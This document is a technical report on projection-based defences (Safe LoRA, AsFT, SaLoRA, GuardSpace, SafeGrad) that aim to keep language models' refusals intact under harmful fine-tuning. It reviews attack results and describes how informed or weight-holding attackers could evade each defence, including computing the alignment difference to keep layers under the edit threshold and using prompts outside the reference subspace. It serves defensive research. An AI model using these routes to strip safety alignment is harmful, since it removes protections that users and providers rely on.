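# Projection-based safety preservation under adaptive harmful fine-tuning

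## How fine-tuning weakens safety, and what projection is meant to prevent

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions or malware. Many of these companies also let customers fine-tune the models, which means training them further on the customer's own data to suit the customer's work. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals, either deliberately or by accident. One family of defences allows fine-tuning but uses projection, a standard operation in linear algebra, to block changes to the model along directions thought to carry its safety behaviour. How much protection this gives depends a good deal on what the attacker can choose.

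### Alignment, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model's weights are a very large number of adjustable values arranged in matrices. The model converts text into vectors, each layer multiplies those vectors by its matrices, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word or word piece. Pre-training sets the weights by having the model predict large amounts of text, some of it harmful. Safety alignment then trains the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. The two common methods are instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate written examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Both change the same weights that the model's other abilities depend on, so there is no separate safety component that later training could leave unchanged.

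Fine-tuning starts from the aligned weights and continues training on a smaller dataset of prompts and target answers. The loss is higher when the model gives those answers lower probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Training on target answers that comply with harmful requests makes compliance more probable. Even harmless target answers may disturb the model's refusals, because the loss has no term that penalises this.

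Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix W fixed and learns a change BA, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x for an input vector x. A is a short, wide matrix that reduces x to r numbers, where r is small and is called the rank. B is a tall, narrow matrix that turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. If W has 4,096 by 4,096 entries and r = 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 values instead of nearly 17 million. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first, and after training one can add BA to W and discard the adapter. The defences discussed here mostly work on the product BA, which is small enough to inspect and alter.

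### The 2023 result

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little data it takes to undo alignment. They fine-tuned two chat models for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid interface, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public. They then gave each model 330 other harmful instructions, covering 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The share of answers graded 5 rose as follows.

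| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and on Llama-2 it took five gradient steps. OpenAI's screening of training data at the time did not stop any of the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), interprets the result as the removal of guardrails rather than the teaching of new behaviour. That seems right, since ten examples cannot teach a model to write malware, so the ability must have been there already. In the same experiments, fine-tuning on benign datasets also weakened safety, as did identity shifting, which uses no harmful answers but recasts the assistant as one that always obeys.

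Both models are now old, and *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI and Google have since begun to filter uploaded data with moderation models. Newer models still have the same underlying weakness, though. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, most of which were film reviews to be labelled positive or negative. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the resulting model gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful prompts. This rose to 51.0% when 10% of the examples were harmful, and stayed near 54% at higher proportions up to 25%. Accuracy on the reviews held at about 94% throughout, so a customer or provider who checked only the stated task would not have noticed the loss of safety.

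### Scoring harm and usefulness

The unsafe ratio, usually written p, is the share of openly harmful examples in a fine-tuning dataset. Most tests of defences use values between 0 and 0.25. The ratio can mislead when the size of the dataset is ignored. A dataset of 1,000 examples with a ratio of 0.05 contains 50 harmful examples, while the smallest attack by Qi and colleagues used 10 examples and had a ratio of 1.

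The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful prompts judged unsafe. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a moderation classifier, using prompts that were not in the training data. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 2.4% before any fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics problems raised the score to 8.8% with clean data, 40.8% at an unsafe ratio of 0.05, and 60.0% at 0.20. At 0.15, however, the score was 34.0%, lower than at 0.05. This probably reflects variation between runs, so a difference of a few points between two defences is weak evidence that one is better.

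Other papers use different measures. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports an average GPT-4 grade on the 1 to 5 scale and an attack success rate that counts an answer as harmful if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Phrase matching is easy but crude, since it counts a garbled answer with no apology as a successful attack and an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal. The "harmfulness rate" of Qi and colleagues is stricter because it counts only answers with a grade of 5. A harmful score of 5% in two papers may therefore describe quite different models, so comparisons are safest within a single paper's experiments.

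If papers measured only harm, the best defence would be to refuse to train the model at all, so they also report usefulness, most often as accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Accuracy is easy to measure when a task has one right answer. For summaries, Hsu and colleagues measured word overlap with a reference summary, and for open conversation they had GPT-4 grade the answers. Lost usefulness is harder to see when fine-tuning improved accuracy only a little. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, LoRA training raised Llama-2's accuracy on film reviews from 28.9% to 94.5%, but on mathematics problems only from 13.8% to 23.8%. A defence that wiped out half of the gain in mathematics would therefore lower accuracy by only five points. Neither harm nor usefulness measures detect whether a model has started to refuse harmless questions outside the task, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in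 *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, count as a safety failure in its own right.

### Projection, and three places to apply it

An arrow on squared paper that runs three squares to the right and four squares up is five squares long. Projection splits it into its rightward and upward parts and keeps one of them. If "up" is the direction to protect, projection keeps the rightward part, which is three squares long and has no upward movement. This removes some of the arrow's original movement, and it would remove almost all of it if the arrow pointed almost straight up.

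A weight update or a gradient is such an arrow with millions or billions of coordinates, and the same arithmetic applies. Removing the part of a gradient g that lies along a direction s gives g − (g·s / s·s)s, where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. With several protected directions, projection removes the part of g that lies in the subspace they span. Some defences do the reverse and keep only the part inside a chosen subspace, assuming it contains the safe changes. Both approaches first require finding the safety subspace, usually from a reference set of harmful prompts or safe answers, or by comparing the model's weights before and after alignment.

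All this assumes that safety depends on only a few directions in weight space. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) offers some support for this. Gradients computed from different refusal examples lay in a low-dimensional subspace, and the gradient from a single example had an overlap above 0.8 with the gradient from a whole batch. Different refusal examples therefore push the weights in nearly the same way. These results do not establish that harmful training moves the weights only along those directions, or that useful training can work without them.

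Defences apply projection at different stages. Safe LoRA applies it after ordinary training, projecting the finished update only in layers where it has moved too far from the alignment direction. Because the constraint isn't applied during training, the method is easy to add and takes little extra compute, but training can't adjust the adapter to learn the task in another way.

GuardSpace, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies a fixed projection matrix P to the adapter throughout training. The layer computes (W′ + BAP)x, where W′ is the original matrix adjusted so that training starts from the original outputs. P is chosen to map the inputs from the reference set to zero. Suppose, for example, that every harmful prompt in the reference set reaches a layer as a vector whose last coordinate is zero. A weight change that depends only on the last coordinate then adds nothing to the layer's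 output on those prompts, however large the change becomes. Such unused directions form the null space of the reference prompts. The guarantee covers only the reference prompts, so the method relies on new harmful prompts resembling them.

SafeGrad, a method from Yi and colleagues, computes two gradients at every training step, one from the customer's data and one from a set of safe answers. If the two point in opposing directions, it removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient before taking the step. *SPARD* (2026) describes a similar method, which alternates ordinary steps on the task with projections back onto a region defined by safe data. These methods can adjust as the model changes, but they require extra computation throughout training.

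### Who the attacker is

Whoever runs the training has to carry out the projection. This is not a problem when the provider runs the training and the attacker is an ordinary customer, as most of the literature assumes. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the attacker uploads a dataset for a legitimate task with a fraction of harmful question-and-answer pairs mixed in, and controls nothing else. This report calls such a customer the mixing attacker. Huang and colleagues include customers who upload harmful data unknowingly because they never checked it, and think these are more common. They suggest that deliberate attackers may want to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers come from the provider's own servers.

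The informed customer has the same access but knows which defence the provider uses. Li and colleagues' survey distinguishes what an attacker can access from what an attacker knows, and awareness of the defence belongs to the second category. This knowledge could matter a great deal against projection. The customer could leave out openly harmful examples, look for examples whose gradients do not oppose the safety gradient and therefore pass through the projection unchanged, or concentrate on kinds of harm that the reference set probably lacks. If the underlying model is public, the customer could test these strategies on their own copy before uploading anything.

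The weight holder has downloaded the model and, as *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) explains, can freely choose the data, the training objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and the number of steps. The weight holder can also delete a projection step from the training code. The defender acts once, before release, and the attacker responds afterwards. Both the weight holder and the informed customer are adaptive attackers, meaning they choose their actions in response to the defence.

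Testing a defence against the mixing attacker gives little evidence about whether it will hold against the informed customer or the weight holder. Suppose H(D, T) is the harmful score after training on dataset D by procedure T. The usual experiment reports H(D₀, T₀), where D₀ is a standard mixture and T₀ includes the projection. The informed customer seeks the largest H(D, T₀) over all datasets the provider will accept, while the weight holder seeks the largest H(D, T) over all datasets and procedures, including procedures without projection. Both normally require the model to stay useful as well. If the provider would accept D₀, each attacker has all the options of the one before, so the worst-case score cannot fall from one to the next, and a low H(D₀, T₀) gives no upper bound on it. D₀ is not a hard case either. In the SafeGrad experiments, the harmful training examples and the safe answers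 that guide the projection came from the same source dataset, which is about as close a match as a defender could hope for.

An attacker may fail to find the worst case, and a lack of adaptive testing does not show that a defence is broken. Huang and colleagues note that some defences have been tested only on harmful data and others only on benign data, which leaves little basis for judging how either would perform on the other kind. Results have been discouraging where researchers have given the attacker a little more freedom. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences applied before release, none of them a projection method, by running harmful fine-tuning for three epochs on four open models. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it began, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model and some attacks damaged the model's general ability. The attacker only continued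 training, with the same data and objective throughout each run.

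## Safe LoRA and AsFT: keeping updates along the direction of alignment

Developers often release an open model as both a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and a chat model, which has also had instruction tuning and safety alignment. Subtracting the base weights from the chat weights gives the total change from this additional training. Safe LoRA and a later method, AsFT, both treat this difference as a safety subspace and try to keep fine-tuning inside it. Neither needs a reference set of harmful prompts, because the subspace is computed from the two models' weights. However, the difference also includes changes that taught the model to hold a conversation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

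### How Safe LoRA edits an update

For each layer, Hsu and colleagues compute V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. The base model normally serves as the unaligned one. They got nearly the same results with a chat model whose refusals they had removed by harmful fine-tuning. From V they build the projector

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped and ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse. Multiplying the finished LoRA update ΔW = BA by C keeps the part that changes the layer's output in directions V can also produce. Safe LoRA then measures how similar the update is to its own projection:

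cos(ΔW, CΔW) = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖).

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the bars mean length. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW in that layer. Otherwise, ΔW stays unchanged.

If the update is again the arrow that runs three squares right and four up, and V covers only the rightward direction, the projection is three squares long and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. A threshold of 0.35 would leave the whole arrow unchanged, including its upward part, while a threshold of 0.7 would reduce it to its rightward part. With an exact projector, the similarity always equals the fraction of the update's length that projection keeps, so at τ = 0.35 Safe LoRA edits only the layers where projection removes more than 65% of the length.

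If V is square and its columns can produce every possible output direction, the formula makes C the identity matrix, and projection changes nothing. In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues used a substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which takes about 1/250 of the time to compute. This is not strictly a projection, because applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. It favours the directions that alignment changed most, but it can also shrink the update as a whole, so some of Safe LoRA's benefit may come from weakening the update rather than from selecting its safe part.

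### Results on harmful and mixed data

The first test used only harmful data, the 100 examples from Qi and colleagues. Ordinary LoRA training raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average GPT-4 harm grade, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 1.058 to 4.66. Safe LoRA, applied to every layer, brought it back to 1.055. The attack success rate returned to its original 3.03%, and the score on MT-Bench, a general conversation test graded from 1 to 10, was 6.34, compared with 6.31 for the original model. Nearly restoring the original scores is the right outcome for a dataset with nothing useful in it, but deleting the adapter would have done the same, so the test gives little evidence about whether projection can separate harmful changes from useful ones.

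In a better test, Hsu and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. With τ set to 0.35, Safe LoRA edited 7 of the 64 adapted weight matrices. The last row of the table shows a simpler defence, which adds ten safe examples to the training data.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Overlap with reference summary | Average harm grade (1–5) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
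| Before fine-tuning | 34.0% | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| LoRA, summaries only | 49.6% | 1.27 | 9.7% |
| LoRA, mixed data | 50.7% | 2.63 | 45.5% |
| Safe LoRA, mixed data | 49.8% | 1.30 | 8.8% |
| LoRA, mixed data plus ten safe examples | 50.2% | 1.32 | 10.3% |

Here Safe LoRA kept nearly all of the summarising gain and reduced harm to about the level of fine-tuning on summaries alone. This is reasonable evidence that it specifically removed something harmful. But ten safe examples did almost as well, and slightly better on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Safe LoRA was much less effective on Google's Gemma, where the harm grade fell only from 3.80 to 2.21, the attack success rate was still 32%, and summary overlap dropped by about 3.5 points.

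In an earlier version of the paper, Hsu and colleagues show that a threshold of τ = 0.35 edits 11% of the adapted matrices, 0.5 edits 48% and 0.8 edits all of them. Summaries tend to get worse as more matrices are edited. When harmful examples made up 30% and 50% of the data, they edited 18 and 34 matrices, and the harm grade stayed between 1.2 and 1.35. A provider would have to choose how many matrices to edit without knowing how much of a customer's data is harmful. The provider could get some indication from the update itself, since purely harmful training left it much further from its projection than benign training did.

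### AsFT: a penalty during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, argue that editing some layers after training can disrupt features that the layers learned together. Their method uses the same alignment difference but acts throughout training, by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖².

I is the identity matrix, so (I − C)ΔW is the part of the update orthogonal (at right angles) to the alignment difference. The number λ sets how strongly that part is penalized. Training can still increase it whenever the task loss falls by more than the penalty rises, so this is a softer constraint than projection. The limitation involving V applies here too, because the penalty is always zero if V covers every output direction.

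In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples with λ = 1. The tasks included sorting news articles into four categories and solving school mathematics problems. For comparison, they ran Safe LoRA with 40 edited matrices, the number they found gave it the best balance. The table gives harmful scores at each unsafe ratio.

| Task and method | Clean data | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
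|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, LoRA | 2.4% | 16.4% | 17.6% | 24.4% | 46.8% |
| News, Safe LoRA | 2.4% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 4.2% | 20.0% |
| News, AsFT | 1.6% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Mathematics, LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Mathematics, Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 33.2% | 40.8% |
| Mathematics, AsFT | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% |

AsFT has a clear advantage on mathematics and at the highest ratio on news. Its average accuracy was within a point of ordinary LoRA's on both tasks, while Safe LoRA lost about two points on news. When 60% of the news data was harmful, the two defences were close, at 22.0% for AsFT and 23.8% for Safe LoRA.

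There are two reasons not to read the mathematics rows too closely. The LoRA figures match those in Zhang and colleagues' GuardSpace comparison to the decimal, so the two papers probably did not measure them independently. Yang and colleagues also report a separate experiment that varies the penalty weight λ, in which the harmful score for mathematics at λ = 1 and a ratio of 0.10 is 3.2%, not 14.4%. In the same experiment, raising λ from 1 to 100 on news lowered the harmful score from 4.0% to 0.8% but also cut accuracy from 84.3% to 74.5%.

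### The narrow safety basin

The case for the penalty depends on Yang and colleagues' claim that a model's weights can move far along the alignment direction without making it unsafe, but only a short way in a harmful direction. They call the safe region a "narrow safety basin". To measure it, they shifted the weights of three chat models by increasing amounts and gave each shifted model 80 harmful prompts, counting an answer as unsafe if it contained no refusal phrase. The table gives the largest shift that kept each model within their safety limit.

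| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The gap is large, but the harmful direction came from actual harmful fine-tuning, so we would expect it to be dangerous. AsFT penalises every direction orthogonal to the alignment direction, and this experiment does not show that most of them are dangerous. Earlier work by Peng and colleagues (2024), which Yang and colleagues build on, suggests that most are not. It found that models stay safe under moderate shifts in random directions, and in a space with billions of dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction.

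A second measurement has the same problem. The cosine between the harmful and alignment directions averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. Yang and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the alignment direction encodes safety. But these cosines correspond to angles of about 89.96 and 89.5 degrees, so both are close to a right angle. They also don't report the cosine for benign fine-tuning. If useful updates are just as orthogonal to the alignment direction, the penalty acts on them as well.

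Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse penalty, on movement along the alignment direction, and harmful scores stayed high. This fits their account, but it would also happen if nearly all of an update were orthogonal to it, because AsFT's penalty would then shrink almost the whole update while the reverse penalty would do almost nothing. A plain penalty on update size would help distinguish these explanations. In AsFT's favour, accuracy held up at λ = 1, so the penalty did not simply stop the model from learning.

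### Keeping to one subspace and out of another

Safe LoRA and AsFT keep updates along a direction associated with safety, while GuardSpace and SafeGrad keep them away from such directions. These approaches are consistent because the methods build their subspaces from different things. Safe LoRA and AsFT use the change that alignment made to the weights. GuardSpace uses the layer inputs that harmful prompts produce, and SafeGrad uses the current gradient on safe answers.

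A small example shows the difference. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one active on harmful prompts and the other on task prompts, and two outputs, one that promotes refusal and one that represents the subject matter. Suppose alignment changed only one of the four weights connecting them, the one from the harmful-prompt input to the refusal output.

| Weight that fine-tuning tries to change | Projection onto the alignment difference | Null space of harmful prompts |
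|---|---|---|
| Harmful input to refusal output | Allows | Blocks |
| Harmful input to subject output | Blocks | Blocks |
| Task input to refusal output | Allows | Allows |
| Task input to subject output | Blocks | Allows |

Projection onto the alignment difference restricts which outputs can change, while the null-space method restricts which inputs can trigger a change. The two methods agree on half of the weights, and both could be useful. Later experiments directly test whether either subspace is specific to safety.

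The first row of the table points to a weakness in projection. It keeps movement in both directions along a line, so fine-tuning can lower the weight that alignment raised. In a real model, adding −V to the chat weights restores the base model. This update lies wholly inside the subspace, so an exact projector leaves it unchanged and AsFT's penalty on it is zero. A LoRA adapter usually has too low a rank to reproduce −V fully, but it might approximate it. The harmful data that Yang and colleagues used moved the model almost entirely in other directions, and it is unclear whether an attacker could find data that moves it along −V.

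Yang and colleagues also offer a variant for models with no public base version. It estimates harmful directions from harmful data and keeps updates orthogonal to them, so it belongs with the methods that avoid a subspace. Across the five news datasets, its harmful score averaged 12.4%, compared with 4.1% for standard AsFT and 21.5% for ordinary LoRA. Its worst score was 26.0%, at the highest unsafe ratio.

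### An independent test of Safe LoRA

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council published a broader evaluation, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They object that earlier papers chose their training settings almost arbitrarily. A practitioner would normally choose the settings that give the best accuracy, so the researchers did the same and then measured safety.

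The experiments covered four models, two from the Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with between 1 and 8 billion weights. The five fine-tuning datasets were all benign: general instructions, school mathematics, science questions with written reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and true-or-false reading questions. Each model was fine-tuned on each dataset with four LoRA settings, which combined rank 16 or 64 with adapters on either two attention matrices per layer or all of the layer's matrices. The safety test used 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, classified each answer as harmful or harmless.

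The table compares the most accurate LoRA model with the most accurate Safe LoRA model on two of the tasks.

| Task and model | LoRA accuracy | LoRA harmful score | Safe LoRA accuracy | Safe LoRA harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 1B | 35.8% | 11.2% | 32.7% | 7.2% |
| Mathematics, Llama 8B | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 4B | 72.8% | 8.5% | 79.1% | 6.9% |
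| Mathematics, Qwen 8B | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
| Science reasoning, Llama 1B | 55.4% | 10.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% |
| Science reasoning, Llama 8B | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Science reasoning, Qwen 4B | 75.3% | 14.2% | 76.8% | 8.3% |
| Science reasoning, Qwen 8B | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Safe LoRA chosen this way had a lower harmful score than LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task with measurable accuracy, and a higher one in 5. It also lost accuracy in 11 of the 16. Choosing the safest Safe LoRA model instead lowered harm further but sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. Llama 8B's accuracy in mathematics, for example, fell to 49.7%. Safe LoRA therefore helps more often than not, but a provider cannot assume that it will help with a new model and task. For both 8B models, harmfulness at the end of training was generally close to where it had started, so there was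 often little damage to repair.

### When a safety judge misreads an answer

The most striking harmful score in the evaluation was 48.7%, for Qwen 4B after LoRA training on multiple-choice science. Much of this score probably came from meaningless answers rather than dangerous advice. Models trained to answer with a single letter often responded the same way to harmful requests, and Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe. When a prompt described a murder and asked how to destroy the evidence, a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked that unsafe too. Safe LoRA cut the Qwen score to 5.8%, but it also made answers more coherent, so the drop overstates the improvement in safety.

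Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and very high values often indicate nonsense. They also found that safety conclusions depended on the test prompts: after training on mathematics, Llama 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. A second judge, which checked whether an answer complied with the request rather than whether it was harmful, sometimes showed the opposite trend over the course of training.

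These problems affect the earlier papers unevenly. The Safe LoRA and safety-basin experiments tested for refusal phrases, so they counted garbled text as unsafe. Part of the apparent sharp drop in safety around the basin may therefore be the point at which a model stops writing sensibly. AsFT's news task also trains very short answers, but clean news data gave a harmful score of only 2.4% after ordinary LoRA training, so one-word answers do not seem to have inflated those results. Yang and colleagues also checked the news results with Llama Guard and describe the two judges as closely aligned. AsFT did better on average under both judges, but their scores differed widely elsewhere. For Safe LoRA at an unsafe ratio of 0.20, one judge gave 20.0% and the other 7.2%.

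### The attackers in these tests

Hsu and colleagues tested their defence against a customer who uploads only harmful examples and one who mixes them into a legitimate task. Yang and colleagues tested theirs against the second kind of attacker, using harmful examples from four datasets, and also gave the fine-tuned models disguised harmful prompts. Neither paper tested an attacker who used knowledge of the defence, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test any attacker.

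All three papers included fine-tuning data without harmful answers. Hsu and colleagues got the strongest result of this kind, training Llama-2 on about 50,000 general instructions. The average harm grade rose to 2.25 with ordinary LoRA but only to 1.09 with Safe LoRA. This is good evidence that Safe LoRA limits accidental damage. It is weaker evidence that Safe LoRA protects against a customer who chooses harmless-looking data to weaken refusals, and none of the papers tested identity shifting.

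Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may be able to get around it. *Safety Anchor*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a general reason to expect this: large models are so redundant that an attacker can find other routes to the same harmful behaviour. Safe LoRA leaves alone any layer whose similarity is above the threshold τ. A customer who knows this and has both versions of the model can compute V and look for a dataset that weakens refusals while keeping as many layers as possible above τ. None of the three research teams reports trying this.

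## SaLoRA and GuardSpace: leaving responses to known harmful prompts unchanged

Safe LoRA and AsFT derive their safety subspace from the weights alone. SaLoRA and GuardSpace instead run harmful prompts through the aligned model, record the vectors that enter or leave each layer, and restrict the adapter so that fine-tuning disturbs them as little as possible. A provider needs the chat model but not its base version. It also needs a reference set of harmful prompts, and the protection depends on what that set contains.

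### SaLoRA's fixed safety module

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) first examined how LoRA changes a model's internal vectors. They trained a simple classifier on each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts and their refusals from benign material. On a LoRA-fine-tuned copy of the model, the same classifiers lost more than 10% accuracy at every layer. Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had shifted the vectors that normally trigger a refusal.

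Their remedy is a fixed matrix between the adapter and the layer's output. They took about 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, paired each with a safe answer, and recorded each adapted layer's outputs. A singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the data lies along them, gave the 32 strongest output directions. With these as the columns of a matrix U, the safety module is

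S = I − UUᵀ,

and the layer computes (W′ + SBA)x, with W′ adjusted, as in GuardSpace, to keep the starting outputs unchanged. Training changes A and B but never S.

S removes whatever the adapter would add along those 32 directions. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the adapter can still change the output along the other 4,064 directions, even on the reference prompts, so SaLoRA doesn't leave responses strictly unchanged. It prevents the adapter from changing a small part of each layer's output on any input, on the assumption that refusals depend on that part. GuardSpace protects the whole output, but only for inputs like those in its reference set.

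The module also makes the task harder to learn because it blocks part of every gradient. Li and colleagues compensate by initializing A and B from the parts of W that respond most to the task data. Without this initialization, SaLoRA learned commonsense reasoning less well than ordinary LoRA.

They fine-tuned four chat models for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with harmless answers. They then tested the models on the 30% of AdvBench prompts kept out of the reference set, using Llama Guard 3 to classify the answers. The table gives harmful scores for adapters of rank 16.

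| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

The test and reference prompts come from the same list, which favours SaLoRA. But SaLoRA also helped on a second list, JailbreakBench, where Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 37% after LoRA and between 1% and 5% after SaLoRA, depending on the settings. After training on 15,000 commonsense examples at rank 16, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% accuracy with no harmful answers, while LoRA averaged 59.2% with a harmful score of 7.8%.

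Zhang and colleagues later tried to reproduce SaLoRA in their own set-up, which by default mixes harmful examples into the training data, and found it consistently worse than every baseline they report. They left it out of their tables and gave no figures, so the poor results could come from a faulty reproduction or from the method itself, since training on harmful data can still change the 4,064 output directions that SaLoRA leaves unprotected.

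### GuardSpace step by step

GuardSpace starts by running a few hundred harmful prompts through the chat model. At each linear layer, Zhang and colleagues store the input vector for every token (a word or word piece) as one column of a matrix X. They then compute

C = XXᵀ,

which they call the covariance matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, C has 4,096 rows and columns however many prompts go in. Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue of each is the sum, over all reference tokens, of the squared component along that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that no reference token has any component there.

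GuardSpace then splits off a small piece of the original weights and trains it as the adapter, whereas ordinary LoRA starts with B set to zero. To find this piece, it takes a singular value decomposition of WC and multiplies the result by C⁻¹, which expresses W as a sum of components ranked by how strongly they act on the reference prompts. The weakest 128 components provide the starting values B₀ and A₀, on the reasoning that weights that matter little for harmful prompts are safe to retrain.

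The projector comes from C as well. If the columns of Q are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, then

P = QQᵀ.

Multiplying a vector by P keeps only the part in the null space of the reference prompts. GuardSpace freezes W′ = W − B₀A₀P, so W′ + B₀A₀P equals W when training starts.

The guarantee follows in two lines. If Cq = 0, then 0 = qᵀXXᵀq = ‖qᵀX‖². That is a sum of squares, so every entry of qᵀX must be zero. This holds for every column of Q, which gives PX = 0 and therefore

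(W′ + BAP)X = W′X + BA(PX) = W′X.

B and A multiply a matrix of zeros, so the product is zero regardless of their values, the training data or the number of steps. The same reasoning shows that W′X = WX, the original output. If every trained layer has such a projector, each layer also passes unchanged vectors to the next, so the result holds through the whole network.

The identity preserves the original response whether or not it was safe. It also seems to fix the model's probabilities only for the first token of its reply, because X, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, comes from the prompts alone. Each later token adds input vectors that may have components in the null space. A reply that opens with a refusal will usually continue as one, but the identity doesn't guarantee this. SaLoRA's reference set, by contrast, includes the safe answers.

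The two halves of GuardSpace also need C to have opposite properties. Computing the adapter's starting values requires C⁻¹, which exists only if C has no zero eigenvalues, while the projector consists entirely of directions with zero eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues make C invertible by adding positive values to its diagonal. In the main experiments, they also use different prompts for the two halves, 520 from AdvBench for the starting values and 520 from another dataset for the projector. The paper calls that dataset RealToxicityPrompts but cites and links to SORRY-Bench, a different dataset, so it is unclear which prompts they used to build the projector.

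### A prompt outside the reference set

Suppose a layer has three inputs and a single output that promotes refusal, with weights W = (1, 1, 0), and the reference prompts give it the inputs (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The rows of C are then (5, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Only the third axis has eigenvalue zero, so P keeps the third coordinate of a vector and sets the other two to zero.

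For simplicity, let the adapter start at zero, and suppose harmful training drives BA to (−3, −3, −4). The projector turns this into (0, 0, −4), so the outputs on the reference prompts stay at 2, 1 and 2, as the identity requires. Suppose a new harmful prompt has the vector (1, 1, 0.5), for which the original layer gave a refusal output of 2. The adapter adds −4 × 0.5 = −2, and the output drops to zero. The new vector has length 1.5 and a component of only 0.5 outside the reference plane, but that is enough to cancel the refusal output because nothing limits how large the third weight can grow.

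A harmful request in another language, in computer code or inside a story could likewise have most of its vector inside the reference subspace and a little outside. The provider can add such requests to the reference set, but the adapter can then no longer use the newly protected directions to learn the task. In the example, adding (0, 0, 1) would make P zero, so the adapter could learn nothing.

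How much this matters depends on how far real harmful prompts lie outside the reference subspace. Zhang and colleagues took 180 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a separate dataset, and compared the model's internal vectors for them before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. The vectors still moved with GuardSpace, but the average shift was somewhat reassuring, at 1.74 compared with 9.71 for LoRA.

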